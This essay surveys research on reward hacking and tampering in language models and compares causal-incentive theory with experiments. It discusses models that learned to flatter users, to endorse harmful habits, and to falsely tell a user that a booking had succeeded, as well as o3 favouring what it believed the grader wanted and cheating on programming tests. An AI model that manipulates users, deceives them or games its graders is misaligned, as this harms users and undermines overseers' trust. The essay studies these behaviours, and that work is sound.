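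The causal researchers had noticed this before the language-model experiments. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (2023), Ward, Everitt and colleagues observed that people usually read a post before deciding whether to like it, so a system can gain by influencing them even in a single step. The researchers expected the effect to be stronger over longer interactions. They also gave the example of a person who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses key points, but said it was unclear whether systems at the time were manipulative.

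In 2024, Carroll and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting advice about horizons. A longer horizon gives a system time to learn kinds of influence that take several steps. It also gives the system more time to regain the reward it gives up while influencing someone, as in Bob's case. But a longer horizon can also make a system account for later losses that a myopic system ignores. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

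Invented ratings show how a change of horizon can replace one problem with another. Suppose a chatbot can give honest advice, flatter users until they stop trusting it, or spend the first session making them dependent on it:

| Strategy | First session | Each later session | Total over one | Total over four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| Flattery | 9 | 6 | 9 | 27 |
| Dependence | 5 | 8 | 5 | 29 |

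Training on one session favours flattery, and training on four favours dependence. Over three sessions, flattery, dependence and honest advice all earn 21. Honest advice is not the sole best strategy for any number of sessions.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would heavily weight users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if flattery eventually annoys people. But it could also reward the model for making people dependent, the danger the recommender papers described. To tell which was happening, OpenAI would need to check whether any increase in satisfaction came from better help or from changes in the users.

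The one-turn results contradict the idea that myopia is enough to prevent manipulation, but they don't contradict all of the earlier work. Carroll's account is more accurate than the simple warning about long horizons, but it is also harder to test. If both short and long horizons can reward influence, finding harm at one of them is a weak test of the theory. A useful forecast would need to specify which kind of influence is rewarded at which horizon in a particular product.

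### Using a weakness or creating one

Williams's therapy and political experiments also differ from the 2020 warning. The model learned to endorse wishes and opinions that users already held, so its ratings could rise without any change in their preferences.

The booking assistant exploited a gap in the user's knowledge, leading the user to believe falsely that the booking had succeeded. Carroll's 2024 model counts this as influence because the false belief changes the user's cognitive state. Krueger's phrase about altering preferences fits the case poorly, since the user wanted a flight throughout.

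The advice setting is closest to the warnings in the recommender papers, because the model gained from the actions undecided users took on its advice. But in this setting the harmful action is a good experience for the user, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

This difference affects which remedies would work. A path-specific objective that fixed a gameable user's wishes as they were before the reply would not change the ratings, because the user already wanted encouragement, so the therapist would still learn to encourage the habit. In the advice setting, the same kind of objective could remove the gain by scoring the conversation as if the user had not taken the harmful action. For the booking assistant, designers would have to fix the user's beliefs about the booking, not their wishes.

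In the therapy and political settings, a diagram could correctly show no incentive to change the user's initial wish, while training still rewarded harm because it used the user's immediate rating as the measure of good advice. This flaw is much closer to the gaming that the tampering paper set aside than to the tampering it analysed.

### What a possible incentive can predict

Everitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that causal diagrams predict very little about actual systems, since their diagrams can only rule incentives out. A diagram of a chatbot and its raters therefore can't predict that the chatbot will manipulate anyone, and a well-behaved chatbot doesn't show that the diagram was wrong.

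The diagrams do predict that when designers remove a path, training should no longer reward influence along it. Africa and Ting tested this. When the reward did not depend on the model's own grade, grade inflation was near zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews, but it persisted on summaries. The result supports the causal analysis, although most people could guess without a diagram that a model learns less grade inflation when inflated grades do not increase its reward.

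The causal graphs gave less obvious predictions when a remedy added a new path. Ward and colleagues considered giving human raters an AI helper to point out errors and manipulation. They concluded from the graph that the learning system would still have an incentive to deceive the rater and would gain one to deceive the helper. A year later, Williams's booking assistant, trained on data filtered by a judge, learned to talk users out of booking, and the judge approved many of those conversations. This is not an exact test of the prediction, because the judge did not advise raters, but a developer who had included the path through the judge in a causal graph would have been less surprised.

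### Must a trained model want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner raised a deeper objection, that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that care about reward. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, when it must choose between reward and finishing the task, reliably chooses reward. He thinks most trained agents will not be like this, because reward mainly strengthens the thoughts and habits that came before it.

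In his example, a trainer presses a button when a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing and picking up rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button causes reward, but it has had no practice at trying to get the button pressed. If it cares about tidying, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

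One reply is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their main aim. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever goes with it in training, such as reaching a goal or putting rubbish in bins. He also points out that the proofs that an algorithm will find the best policy assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. If a robot never tries the button, training can't reinforce pressing it.

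Krueger's vocabulary partly answers this objection. An incentive to press the button is *present*, because pressing it would raise the robot's reward, but the robot does not *pursue* it. The early papers can therefore be right that the incentive exists even if Turner is right that the robot won't act on it. Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental goal also doesn't require the agent to understand its actions. The simulated therapist need not want good ratings, since training can reinforce harmful advice simply because a high rating followed it.

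Krueger's definition of a *revealed* incentive assumes enough capacity and training. Turner doubts that we can learn much about real agents from this limiting case, because they may never explore the necessary actions. The definitions clarify the disagreement but don't settle it. Everitt and colleagues reasoned that a future system designed to maximise reward could find tampering exploits because humans can see how those exploits produce reward. Turner's objection is also strong here, since being able to see an exploit doesn't give an agent a reason to use it.

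The two views differ most clearly when a model discovers a way to overwrite its score that training has never rewarded. A reward optimizer would be expected to overwrite the score even if that left the task undone, but Turner's tidy robot would not. The rarity of tampering in the Anthropic study supports Turner. The o3 experiment, in which the model favoured what it believed the grader wanted, somewhat supports the reward-optimizer view. Most cheating on programming tests can't show which view is right, because a model whose only goal is to pass the tests would cheat in the same way.

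Language models may differ from the robot because they are trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reward-related reasoning from the start. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimizer.

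The answer may also depend on the algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on a discussion forum, records an objection from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning methods. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his argument to methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. The agents that Everitt and colleagues propose are designed to score possible futures with an explicit reward function, so they do pursue what that function measures.

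### What the formal work added to earlier warnings

*Concrete Problems* and Russell's book had already warned about these problems in ordinary language. Everitt and colleagues say that most of the designs in their paper came from earlier work, and their contribution was to state which incentive each design removes and under what assumptions.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined an agent as safely interruptible if it acts as it would in a world without interruptions. Everitt and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't specify the agent's incentives. They analyze those incentives separately for agents that plan with and without awareness that their goals may change, and they state the assumptions behind each result. An engineer could not have chosen between these designs using only an informal warning that agents might resist correction.

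The formal work was less useful for predicting what language models would learn first. It gave no estimate of how many raters can be gamed, and it did not predict that a model could become harmful to a few users while its scores on standard safety tests stayed the same. Williams and colleagues learned only from experiments how poorly their filters worked, even after several attempts to improve them, and the result surprised them.

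### Who used the earlier work

Williams and colleagues cite Everitt's tampering paper for their central claim, that reinforcement learning gives systems an incentive to influence the source of their reward. They describe feedback gaming as an example of what earlier authors called feedback tampering and auto-induced distributional shift. They also note that their two ways of gathering data, repeated deployment and training with simulated users, are standard for recommender systems. But they don't use causal influence diagrams to design or analyse their experiments. As evidence that language models flatter people, they cite researchers who had measured this flattery directly in existing models.

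The earlier work's influence on Africa and Ting is harder to trace. They say they extend earlier causal frameworks, and their comparison amounts to a test of one causal arrow. But they cite neither the 2021 tampering paper nor *Agent Incentives*. The only work by Everitt they cite is a 2016 paper on wireheading, written with Marcus Hutter. The later causal work looks relevant because of how the experiment is structured, but that doesn't show it influenced the design.

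Shared authors are the clearest link between the earlier and later work. Carroll went from recommender simulations to the theory of changing preferences and then to language-model experiments. Sebastian Farquhar worked on path-specific objectives before co-leading the work on MONA, which also limits which consequences get credit in training. David Krueger co-wrote *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) with Skalse, Howe and colleagues. It gave the first formal definition of the broader problem of reward hacking. A substitute reward is *unhackable* if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward, and they found this condition usually hard to meet. The definition covers the gaming that the tampering paper excluded, and it compares total rewards instead of causal paths.

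Because of this continuity, the early ideas probably influenced later research, but the later results are also less independent tests of those ideas. Influence on companies is harder to see. OpenAI does not mention causal incentives in its longer account of the GPT-4o update, although its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.
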